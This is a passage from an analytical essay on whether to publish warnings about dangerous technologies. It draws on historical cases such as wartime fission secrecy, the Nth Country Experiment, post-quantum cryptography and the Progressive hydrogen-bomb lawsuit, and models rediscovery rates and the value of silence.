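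The cases are also imperfect guides to a catalogue of future technologies. By 1999 anthrax weapons were decades old, and al-Qaeda could have learned about them from many sources. An adversary is less likely to learn of an unbuilt technology elsewhere, so a warning about one might add more to what it knows, but the technology would also be harder to build.

The known cases are a biased sample, and the bias runs in both directions. Warnings that no terrorist read go unrecorded, and authors who want to illustrate the danger choose cases where something happened, which can make the effect look more common than it is. But some real cases are probably missing too, because adversaries rarely write down where they got their ideas, and outsiders rarely see what they do write. The best example is known only because thieves sold al-Qaeda's computers to a journalist.

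Historians cannot tell from one well-documented case how often public warnings attract adversaries, because they do not know how many warnings there were or how many such cases went unrecorded. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one such case in ten leaves a document that outsiders eventually see. The one memo would then suggest that there were about ten cases. If officials and scientists issued 1,000 public warnings over the same period, about one warning in a hundred attracted an adversary. If only 20 warnings were prominent enough to count, the rate was about one in two.

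Without a warning, the adversary would still have learned of the danger. Silence sometimes draws attention too, as it did when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. And al-Qaeda's leaders would have heard about the attack on the Tokyo subway even if Cohen had said nothing.

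## When does keeping quiet achieve anything?

Keeping quiet about a danger achieves something only if attackers would not soon have thought of it themselves. People who favour open discussion often argue that a danger obvious to defenders is also obvious to attackers, so silence only leaves defenders uninformed. This argument is good only for the catalogue entries that attackers would quickly think of unaided.

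### Counterfactual availability

The counterfactual availability of an idea is the chance that an attacker would come upon it anyway if nobody published it. Suppose attackers find an idea independently at a rate of r per year, so that the chance of discovery on any one day is r/365. The chance that they go T years without finding it is (1 − r/365) multiplied by itself 365T times, which is very nearly e^(−rT). Counterfactual availability over T years is therefore:

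c = 1 − e^(−rT)

The table applies this to two invented entries over five years. It assumes that attackers read a published entry at once.

| Entry | r | c over five years | How much publication adds to the chance that attackers have the idea | Average delay from silence within the five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.8 years |
| Obscure | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.8 years |

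Keeping quiet about the obscure entry will probably prevent attackers from learning of it for the whole five years. Attackers will probably find the obvious entry within that period anyway, but keeping quiet still delays them by nearly two years on average. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders could have done in the meantime had they known about the entry.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but discovery usually gets easier as tools improve. If the obscure entry's rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, its counterfactual availability over five years is about 0.46 instead of 0.10. Compilers who withhold an entry therefore need to review it periodically.

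### Few experts or many amateurs

The value of r depends on who is looking. Lewis and colleagues warned against publicizing even easily discovered ideas where there are many unskilled attackers. But they concluded that defenders can share these ideas widely if they expect only a few, highly sophisticated attackers. Such attackers probably know the ideas already, and sharing them may help the defenders.

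Treating all the attackers as one obscures this difference. Suppose 1,000 unskilled attackers each find the idea at a rate of 0.001 per year. After five years, on average only about 5 of them will have found it, and publication could inform the other 995. Silence would seem pointless if we looked only at the chance that at least one attacker finds the idea in that time, which is over 99 per cent.

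If one in 500 of these people could also carry out the attack, an average of 0.01 people would have both the idea and the ability without publication, compared with 2 after it. This probably overstates the harm of publishing, since the most capable people are also the most likely to have had the idea already. Even so, keeping an idea quiet can be worthwhile even when somebody is certain to think of it.

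### How quickly do others rediscover an idea?

The best-known test of rediscovery is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory began in the spring of 1964. American officials wanted to know how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says Livermore gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use only published sources and unclassified computer support. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three, ending in April 1967 with a hypothetical test of the design.

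The laboratory told officials that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the result "a workable nuclear weapons design". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more sceptical. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he points out that the censored report never shows that anyone but the designers expected the weapon to perform as planned, and that the laboratory's own reviewers thought confidence in its predicted power was unwarranted. The main evidence that the design would have worked is Dobson's recollection, decades later, that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told the team it would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

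Even if the design was sound, the experiment is weak evidence of how fast an ordinary group would rediscover it. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known, and they had two decades of new literature to read. The idea hazard was already public, so the experiment tested how well three able people could fill in the missing data. Nobody has run a comparable test on a weapon that does not yet exist.

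American designers found the key idea for a workable hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951. Soviet designers found their own version in early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). In between, two leading American physicists disagreed about how obvious the idea was. Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952 that working on the earlier ideas, which the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow, would not lead straight to the new one. Edward Teller, who had helped to find the new idea, replied that modifying the earlier ones could well have led to it.

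Each was partly right. The Soviet team spent years on an unworkable early design, as Bethe expected, but found the answer only about three years after the Americans did. If three years is a typical wait, r is about one third and c over five years is about 0.81. But one case is a poor basis for an estimate, and this discovery was not wholly independent, because spying had given Soviet scientists some of the ingredients. The Soviet Union also had a large weapons laboratory, so its r should be about as high as r ever gets.

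### The physicists' silence of 1939 and 1940

The fission physicists tried to slow rediscovery by agreeing not to publish. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

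Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, telling him that a cable about secrecy might follow. None came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that a chain reaction needs. Szilard and his friends then proposed a more detailed scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists and a rival American group agreed to support it.

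Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and a news agency had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the same discovery. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Weart found that this paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

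*Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery of fission, found it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer, though it found little deep analysis of what this meant. But scientists wrote to their governments because of a number that made the bomb look feasible. So withholding data can matter even when the general idea is public.

American physicists achieved an almost complete silence about fission in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which was used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published a result that pointed toward the same element, without realizing it was relevant to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then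 persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a small group, promising the authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original dates. After the war, according to APS News (2024), the editor of the Physical Review proposed publishing 18 nuclear physics letters and articles, including reports on plutonium from early 1941.

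### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The most famous benefit claimed for this silence concerns graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a colleague measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret. German physicists later measured their own graphite, decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

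A newer study makes this much less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, compared both countries' wartime reports and found that German graphite really was too impure. A German physicist reported the impurities within months of the discouraging measurement. The German Army acknowledged them in its February 1942 review but thought purer material was practically impossible to produce. Fermi's favourable figure probably resulted from experimental error, and by January 1941 his team was struggling with the same puzzle as the Germans. The Americans got past it because they found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and could take over a manufacturer's production to use it.

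If Fermi's figure had appeared in print, German physicists might have searched harder for better graphite, especially as the figure matched an estimate Werner Heisenberg made for the army in 1939. But they would still have lacked the raw material, and they would have needed the support of army officials who, as the Deutsches Museum explains, had concluded by then that the research could not affect the outcome of the war. Szilard could not have known any of this in 1940, so the silence was a sensible precaution, but it probably did not stop a German reactor.

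### When silence becomes a signal

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the same silence in American journals and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He had already failed to persuade his colleagues or government officials to restart nuclear research during the war. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1995.

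Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself, because Soviet spies had by then obtained a British report saying that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviet Union did not get the idea from Flerov or the missing papers, since another Soviet scientist, Victor Maslov, had already appealed to the defence commissar for a military nuclear programme in February 1941, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists (Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). The missing papers added evidence that a capable rival took the idea seriously, which is the kind of evidence sceptical officials want.

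Silence is evidence that something has changed only when readers expect papers. If a field averages one paper a month, the chance of a year without any is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million, so a reader can be nearly certain that something has changed. If it averages one paper a year, the chance of an empty year is 37 per cent, so the gap is weak evidence. A topic that nobody has written about can stay unmentioned without attracting notice. Catalogue compilers are therefore in a better position than the fission physicists, provided they decide what to withhold before anyone has published on it.

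Clumsy censorship is worse than an unexplained gap because it shows which work worries people. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a deadly bird flu virus contagious in a mammal. He had already submitted a paper when an American advisory board recommended against publishing it and a similar one. High-level government meetings and a moratorium on such research followed. Lewis and colleagues warn that this kind of publicity also rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations.

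Livermore's managers worried about much smaller signals. They made the young designers in the Nth Country Experiment communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because a supervisor's surprised expression or "raised eyebrows" might reveal that the designers were on the right track. A catalogue's compilers face the same difficulty when a journalist asks whether some technology is on the list. Refusing to answer gives nothing away only if they also refuse when asked about harmless technologies.

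### Experts and the obvious

The main weakness of the obviousness argument is that it relies on experts to estimate r, and they tend to overrate how obvious their own ideas are. Weart found that in early 1939 only Fermi's group and the French team were doing experiments to look for neutrons from fission, yet both believed that nuclear laboratories everywhere were doing the same. This mistake mattered because one of Joliot's reasons for refusing the pact was his fear that others would publish first.

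In 1946 a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania offered a publisher a book on fission. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* shows that the introduction assured readers the book contained nothing any physicist "could not already know", provided the physicist had taken the time to rework the official American report and the recent literature. Most unskilled attackers could not meet that condition. The physicists had also extrapolated beyond the official report wherever their own knowledge allowed.

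Hindsight can also make an idea seem more obvious than it was, so its obviousness to someone who already has it is weak evidence that others would think of it. The scientists who called the mousepox result predictable did so after reading it. The Berkeley physicists who published in June 1940 had a vital clue to plutonium in their own data and did not recognize it, although Turner had worked out the connection a few weeks earlier.

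If an expert puts r at 0.5 when it is really 0.02, they will think five years of silence lowers the chance of attackers having the idea by 8 percentage points, when the true reduction is 90. Even an expert who thinks the two rates equally likely should expect silence to lower the chance by about 49 points. Overestimating r is also harder to correct than underestimating it, because compilers can publish a withheld entry later but cannot withdraw a published one.

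If an idea has been within reach for ten years and nobody has mentioned it publicly, it is probably not obvious. If people come up with it at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of such a long silence is below 1 per cent, while at 0.02 a year it is 82 per cent. This inference holds only if the people who have the idea talk about it, though. Szilard withheld his reactor paper, and after the mousepox experiment stories circulated of researchers who had quietly destroyed their virus stocks when they got a frightening result.

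## What do defenders gain from an early public forecast?

An early public forecast gives defenders time to build a defence and find its faults. The fullest example is post-quantum cryptography, the encryption and signature methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. In 1994 a mathematician published a way to break the public-key encryption on which the internet now depends, but it needed a quantum computer that did not yet exist. Thirty-two years later nobody has announced a machine that could do it, and the leading web browsers already support a replacement for that encryption.

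### What Shor's algorithm would do

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets. A website publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who found the two primes could work out the private key. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in any useful time when the number has 617 digits, a common size.

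Peter Shor of AT&T presented a faster method at a conference in Santa Fe in November 1994. The full version, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, describes the method as running on a "hypothetical quantum computer".

The algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15.

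For a 617-digit number, the repeating pattern of powers is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold many powers in one combined state and make most of the wrong answers cancel, so a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's length. A similar method solves the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty protects most other public-key systems in common use.

The obstacle is the hardware. Qubits, the units that hold the combined state, are easily disturbed, and errors ruin a long calculation. Shor published a way to correct such errors in 1995, but it uses many physical qubits to do the work of one reliable qubit. In 2001, researchers at IBM and Stanford factored 15 with seven qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated in 2019 that factoring a 617-digit number would take 20 million qubits. Gidney cut the estimate to under a million in 2025, and Google's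 2026 estimates put the danger closer still. However, *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing* (Willrich, 2026) described existing quantum computers as still in development.

### From a conference paper to a standard

Most forecasters can only describe a danger, but Shor published the attack itself, so cryptographers could see exactly which mathematical problems it solved and build on different ones. Many chose lattice problems, which roughly amount to finding the point nearest a given location in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. By 2006 the field had enough researchers to hold an international workshop on post-quantum cryptography.

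The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for post-quantum cryptography in 2016. Anyone could submit or analyse a method, as Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) recounts, and international teams designed the winners. NIST accepted 69 candidates for the first round, chose four in July 2022, and published its first three final standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. NIST is still evaluating more signature methods, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists a status report on them from May 2026.

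Adoption has been quick where a software update is enough. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began preparing in 2019 and switched on post-quantum encryption for all the sites it serves in 2022 (Cloudflare, 2026). Browsers must also support the new method, and Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the share of human traffic using it passed half in October 2025. By December 2026 it was 73 per cent of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) notes that the messaging services Signal and iMessage also use ML-KEM.

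These figures overstate how safe the internet is, because they describe one company's network and cover only the step in which two computers agree on a key. To prove that a website is genuine, the same connections still rely on digital signatures based on the old mathematics. Signatures are harder to replace because the new ones are larger, and because browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates all have to change together. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA still counted routers, email servers and databases among the products in which post-quantum methods were not widely available.

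Governments have therefore set deadlines. An American executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems, apart from national security systems, to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Federal Register, 2026). NIST had earlier proposed disallowing the old methods only after 2035 (Regenscheid, 2026). New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Australia plans to finish its transition by 2030 (GSMA, *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*). Google and Microsoft are aiming for 2029. Cloudflare had the same target until 3 December 2026, when it moved the date to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research (Cloudflare, 2026).

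NIST admits in its own guidance that the federal deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). This is a strange position 32 years after the warning. Two-thirds of that time had passed before NIST opened its competition.

### Mosca's inequality

The deadlines are urgent even though the machine may be years away, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem into a simple inequality in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015). Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone has a machine that can break it. Data are exposed if:

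x + y > z

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, the migration will take 8, and the machine will arrive in 15. Some data will be exposed even if work starts today, because 10 + 8 is more than 15. Anything sent in the first 5 years will no longer be sensitive when the machine arrives. But the organisation will still be using the old encryption from year 5 to year 8, and an adversary who records that traffic will be able to read it while it still matters. The last data sent this way will be exposed for 3 years.

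The same figures show how much a forecast helps defenders. The table assumes that an adversary records everything and that the whole organisation switches over on the last day of the migration.

| When the migration starts | When it ends | Traffic the machine can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 8 | 3 years' worth |
| Year 5 | Year 13 | 8 years' worth |
| Year 15, when the machine appears | Year 23 | 18 years' worth |

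An organisation that acts on the forecast at once loses 3 years of traffic, while one that hears nothing until the machine appears loses 18. Each year of delay adds a year of lost traffic. Real organisations replace their systems gradually, so their losses would be smaller, but starting early would still prevent most of them.

For signatures, x is usually zero, because a forger needs the machine when forging the signature. With y at 8 and z at 15, the organisation's signatures are safe, which helps explain why the American order puts encryption first.

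The hard part is estimating z, the time until a quantum computer can break today's public-key encryption. In the 2015 paper, Mosca gave a one in seven chance that somebody would break 617-digit RSA keys by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. Cloudflare took the 2031 deadline for signatures as a sign that the US government sees a real chance of such a machine around then. If one arrives in 2031, an adversary could decrypt traffic recorded since 2021 that still mattered, if the sender had not yet upgraded when it was sent. So some data will probably be exposed despite the early warning, because the response to it was slow.

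### What openness contributed

Cryptographers can't prove that most encryption methods are secure, so they trust one after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. This testing takes years and works best when anyone can take part.

Two candidates in the NIST competition show why this matters. Rainbow, a signature method published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed how to recover a private key for its smallest version in about a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing keys, had reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven broke it in July 2022. Their program broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

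Both attacks ran on ordinary computers, so a government that had adopted Rainbow or SIKE to protect itself from a future quantum computer would have been vulnerable to an attacker with a laptop. SIKE's underlying idea had gone unbroken for 11 years and Rainbow for 17. If defenders had learned of the quantum threat only five years before it arrived, they might well have standardized one of these schemes.

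The attack on the encryption method SIKE relied on a 1997 theorem in pure mathematics. An attacker could have connected the theorem to SIKE, just as one might connect two facts in a hazard catalogue. Because SIKE was public and almost nobody relied on it yet, the first people to report the connection could publish it without hurting anyone. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real browser traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both.

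Public testing continued after the standards were published. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Two weeks earlier, it had shared the results with several of the cryptographers who wrote the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The cryptographers found the attack hopelessly impractical against the standards, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. But they expected improvements, and could not say whether these would ever threaten the methods in use. They advised continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. They also advised designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method.

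Browsers and messaging services now depend on ML-KEM, so a practical attack on it would do much more harm than the attack on SIKE did. Openness is therefore most valuable before a scheme is adopted. Afterwards, researchers have to decide how much of each new finding to publish.

Keeping Shor's algorithm secret in 1994 would probably have protected very little. An attacker needs a large quantum computer to use it, so only a state or a very large company could benefit, and some states employ mathematicians who might have found it themselves. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised an equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. If an agency had secretly discovered Shor's algorithm, it could have prepared to read the world's encrypted traffic while banks and hospitals knew nothing of the danger.

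### What the forecast cost

The forecast also gave people a reason to build the machine. Quantum computing had few known uses before 1994, and Shor's algorithm gave intelligence agencies an obvious one. The Washington Post reported in January 2014, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that America's National Security Agency was trying to build a quantum computer as part of a $79.7 million research programme. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed the order to protect federal systems from quantum computers, and on the same day he signed another launching "a national effort" to create one (Defense One, 2026).

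It is hard to say how much of this investment Shor's paper caused. Quantum computers should also be useful for simulating molecules and materials, which physicists proposed in the early 1980s, and the second order covers sensors and supply chains as well. The paper probably brought the machine forward, reducing Mosca's z, but nobody knows by how many years. It also gave defenders their only chance to finish y in time. If publication cut z from 40 years to 35, defenders still benefited, because without it they would have had no lead time.

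A more direct harm is that adversaries store encrypted traffic to read later. They have little reason to keep messages they have no hope of ever reading, and Shor's 1994 paper gave them some hope. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. But spies kept unreadable messages long before Shor's paper. American codebreakers began working on stored Soviet telegrams in 1943 and were still decrypting some of them in 1980. Agencies would probably have kept the most valuable traffic anyway, and the forecast may have led them to keep more traffic for longer.

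The White House estimated in July 2024 that the migration would cost the federal government about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. If large quantum computers turn out to be impossible, much of that money will have been spent on protection against a threat that never existed. The migration may still be useful in a way Shor did not foresee. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, and that these particular weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

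### Which other threats meet the same conditions?

Three conditions made the forecast worth publishing. Defenders had decades of lead time between the public warning and the moment the threat becomes feasible. The attack needed hardware that almost nobody could build, so the published algorithm was useless to terrorists and lone individuals. And defenders can distribute the defence as software, which let Cloudflare protect a very large number of websites remotely. The third condition has exceptions, since the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

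The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE suggest a fourth condition, that researchers can test a defence in public without endangering anyone. Breaking an unused encryption method harms nobody, but testing a vaccine against an engineered virus may require someone to make the virus first.

| Threat | Decades of lead time | Rare hardware | Defence spreads as software | Harmless public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
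| Quantum attack on encryption | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, as seen in 1939 | No, six years | Yes | No | No |
| Virus with a published sequence | No | No, though skill is scarce | Only in part | Seldom |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly | Probably not | No | No |

The atomic bomb shows that a technology's need for rare hardware is not enough to make an early forecast useful to defenders. The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium has kept nuclear weapons out of the hands of individuals for eighty years. But no city could install a defence against the bomb, so an earlier forecast would mainly have helped governments decide whether to build the weapon.

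Biological threats differ from others most in how the defence spreads, because information is only part of that defence. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. Manufacturers then had to produce and deliver the doses, which took much longer to reach poor countries.

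Lead time can make up for some of this. A government with twenty years' notice could stockpile respirators or fit air filters in public buildings. But these are the general defences that Snyder-Beattie favours, and a government can justify buying them without publishing a detailed forecast. A specific forecast is more useful for a defence that has to match the threat, such as a vaccine, but in those cases an attacker can also learn the most from it about what to build.

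Screening DNA orders comes closer to the cryptographic case. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and add newly recognized ones with a software update. An attacker can still look for a company that does not screen, or buy a machine to make DNA in-house. Screening also requires giving companies the list, which is a hazard catalogue that contains the most dangerous sequences themselves.

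## Can ideas be made secret before anyone has them?

A DNA manufacturer can promise to keep its list of dangerous sequences secret, but that promise does not bind a student who works out one of the sequences alone. American law tries to restrict even independent discoveries about nuclear weapons. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which dates from 1946, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment anyone conceives it, whatever sources they used. No appeals court has decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

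### How the law reaches a private thinker

Most government secrets begin when an official judges that disclosing something would damage national security and classifies it. This power does not extend to most private research. The House Committee on Government Operations noted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that, under the executive order then in force, officials could not classify a private researcher's work unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a property interest in it.

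Nuclear information is secret by default. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly and created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept with essentially the same definition. The category covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

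The doctrine follows from the word "all" in the definition of Restricted Data. If a private citizen sketches a working bomb, the sketch is data on the design of atomic weapons. The government hasn't seen it and so hasn't declassified it, which makes it Restricted Data. The citizen commits a crime by passing it on with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In 1979 the maximum penalty was ten years in prison, or life if the citizen intended that result. The government can also ask a court to stop the disclosure in advance. *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) quoted a brief in which the government explained that Congress did not want sensitive information to spread "before the United States had the opportunity to assess its importance".

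Arvin Quist's *Declassifying Classified Information*, a history written for classification officers, describes the Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes that classify information. The Acts never state that Restricted Data is classified, but according to Quist their controls have that effect.

Data can leave the category only by an official decision. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission had to find that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security", and it released rather little. The 1954 Act relaxed the test to "without undue risk", partly so that civilian industry could use nuclear energy. The Energy Department, which now makes these decisions, can also agree with the Defense Department to move data on the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Such moves were irreversible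 until Congress passed a defence act for fiscal 2013 that let officials reverse them, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data*. Leaks do not remove data from the category. Quist records that the Energy Department forbade knowledgeable staff to comment when classified information appeared in print.

The first officials to release atomic bomb secrets used a test much like counterfactual availability. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the American bomb project published the Smyth Report, a general account of the work. Among other conditions, each item in it had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be discoverable within a year by about 15 competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory. The Tolman Committee, which then drew up guidelines for further releases, doubted that concealing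 science could help national security in the long term. It saw a case for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same secrecy would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The government put the doctrine to its most serious test in 1979. The Progressive, a left-leaning monthly in Wisconsin, had asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing people, including Energy Department officials, according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Four physicists from Argonne National Laboratory who helped the magazine's defence wrote the book. Morland then wrote an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. His editors wanted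 to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons without keeping the knowledge from foreign governments.

A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print it and then gave it to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the department the final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

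The government argued that it could censor information from public sources if that information, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm, so it did not have to show that Morland had used a leaked document. Hans Bethe, who had helped develop the bomb, testified in writing that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find them there.

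On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction barring publication until the court could decide the case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

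This is the search argument applied to a single weapon. Warren also recognized how much work it takes to select the right facts. Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions, so the article contained more than its sources did. Warren cited the French fission physicists of the late 1930s to show how long experts can miss an obvious-looking idea. The physicists left an elementary step out of an equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

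He was less convincing when he pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the United States first exploded one. DeVolpi and colleagues observed that most small countries would have no military use for it, because simpler atomic bombs are destructive enough. Other countries may therefore have lacked interest in building one as much as the knowledge to do it.

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but the mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

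The argument can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that publication causes a catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and F the harm done by censorship. Warren in effect favoured censorship when:

pL > F

If L is a billion times F, a chance of just over one in a billion is enough to justify suppression. On this reasoning, a judge could block almost any article about nuclear weapons. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that open debate makes nuclear war less likely, which was the magazine's main reason for publishing.

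The Supreme Court had considered a stricter test in 1971, when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that disclosure must "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which requires a high p however large L is. Warren concluded that the government had met this standard, but many of his findings concerned what publication could do. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the government had fallen well short.

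Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, since the government had no comparable statute to support it in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. Goodale, a lawyer and executive at The New York Times, had argued a few days earlier that the Act did not apply. It forbids people to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data, and a judge in the 1971 case had held that "communicate" in a similar law did not include publishing. Warren decided that "communicate" in the Atomic Energy Act did include publishing.

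The judge first offered the two sides a compromise that the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, in which a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer would help them agree on which technical passages to delete. The Federation had warned that genetic engineering might one day create the same conflict, because it could reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise questions that the public needed to discuss. The two sides did not agree to mediation, so the injunction went ahead.

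### "The secret is out"

In June, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the three concepts the government considered secret were already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which were then available on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one report contained all three concepts. Warren refused in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that an official error had not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

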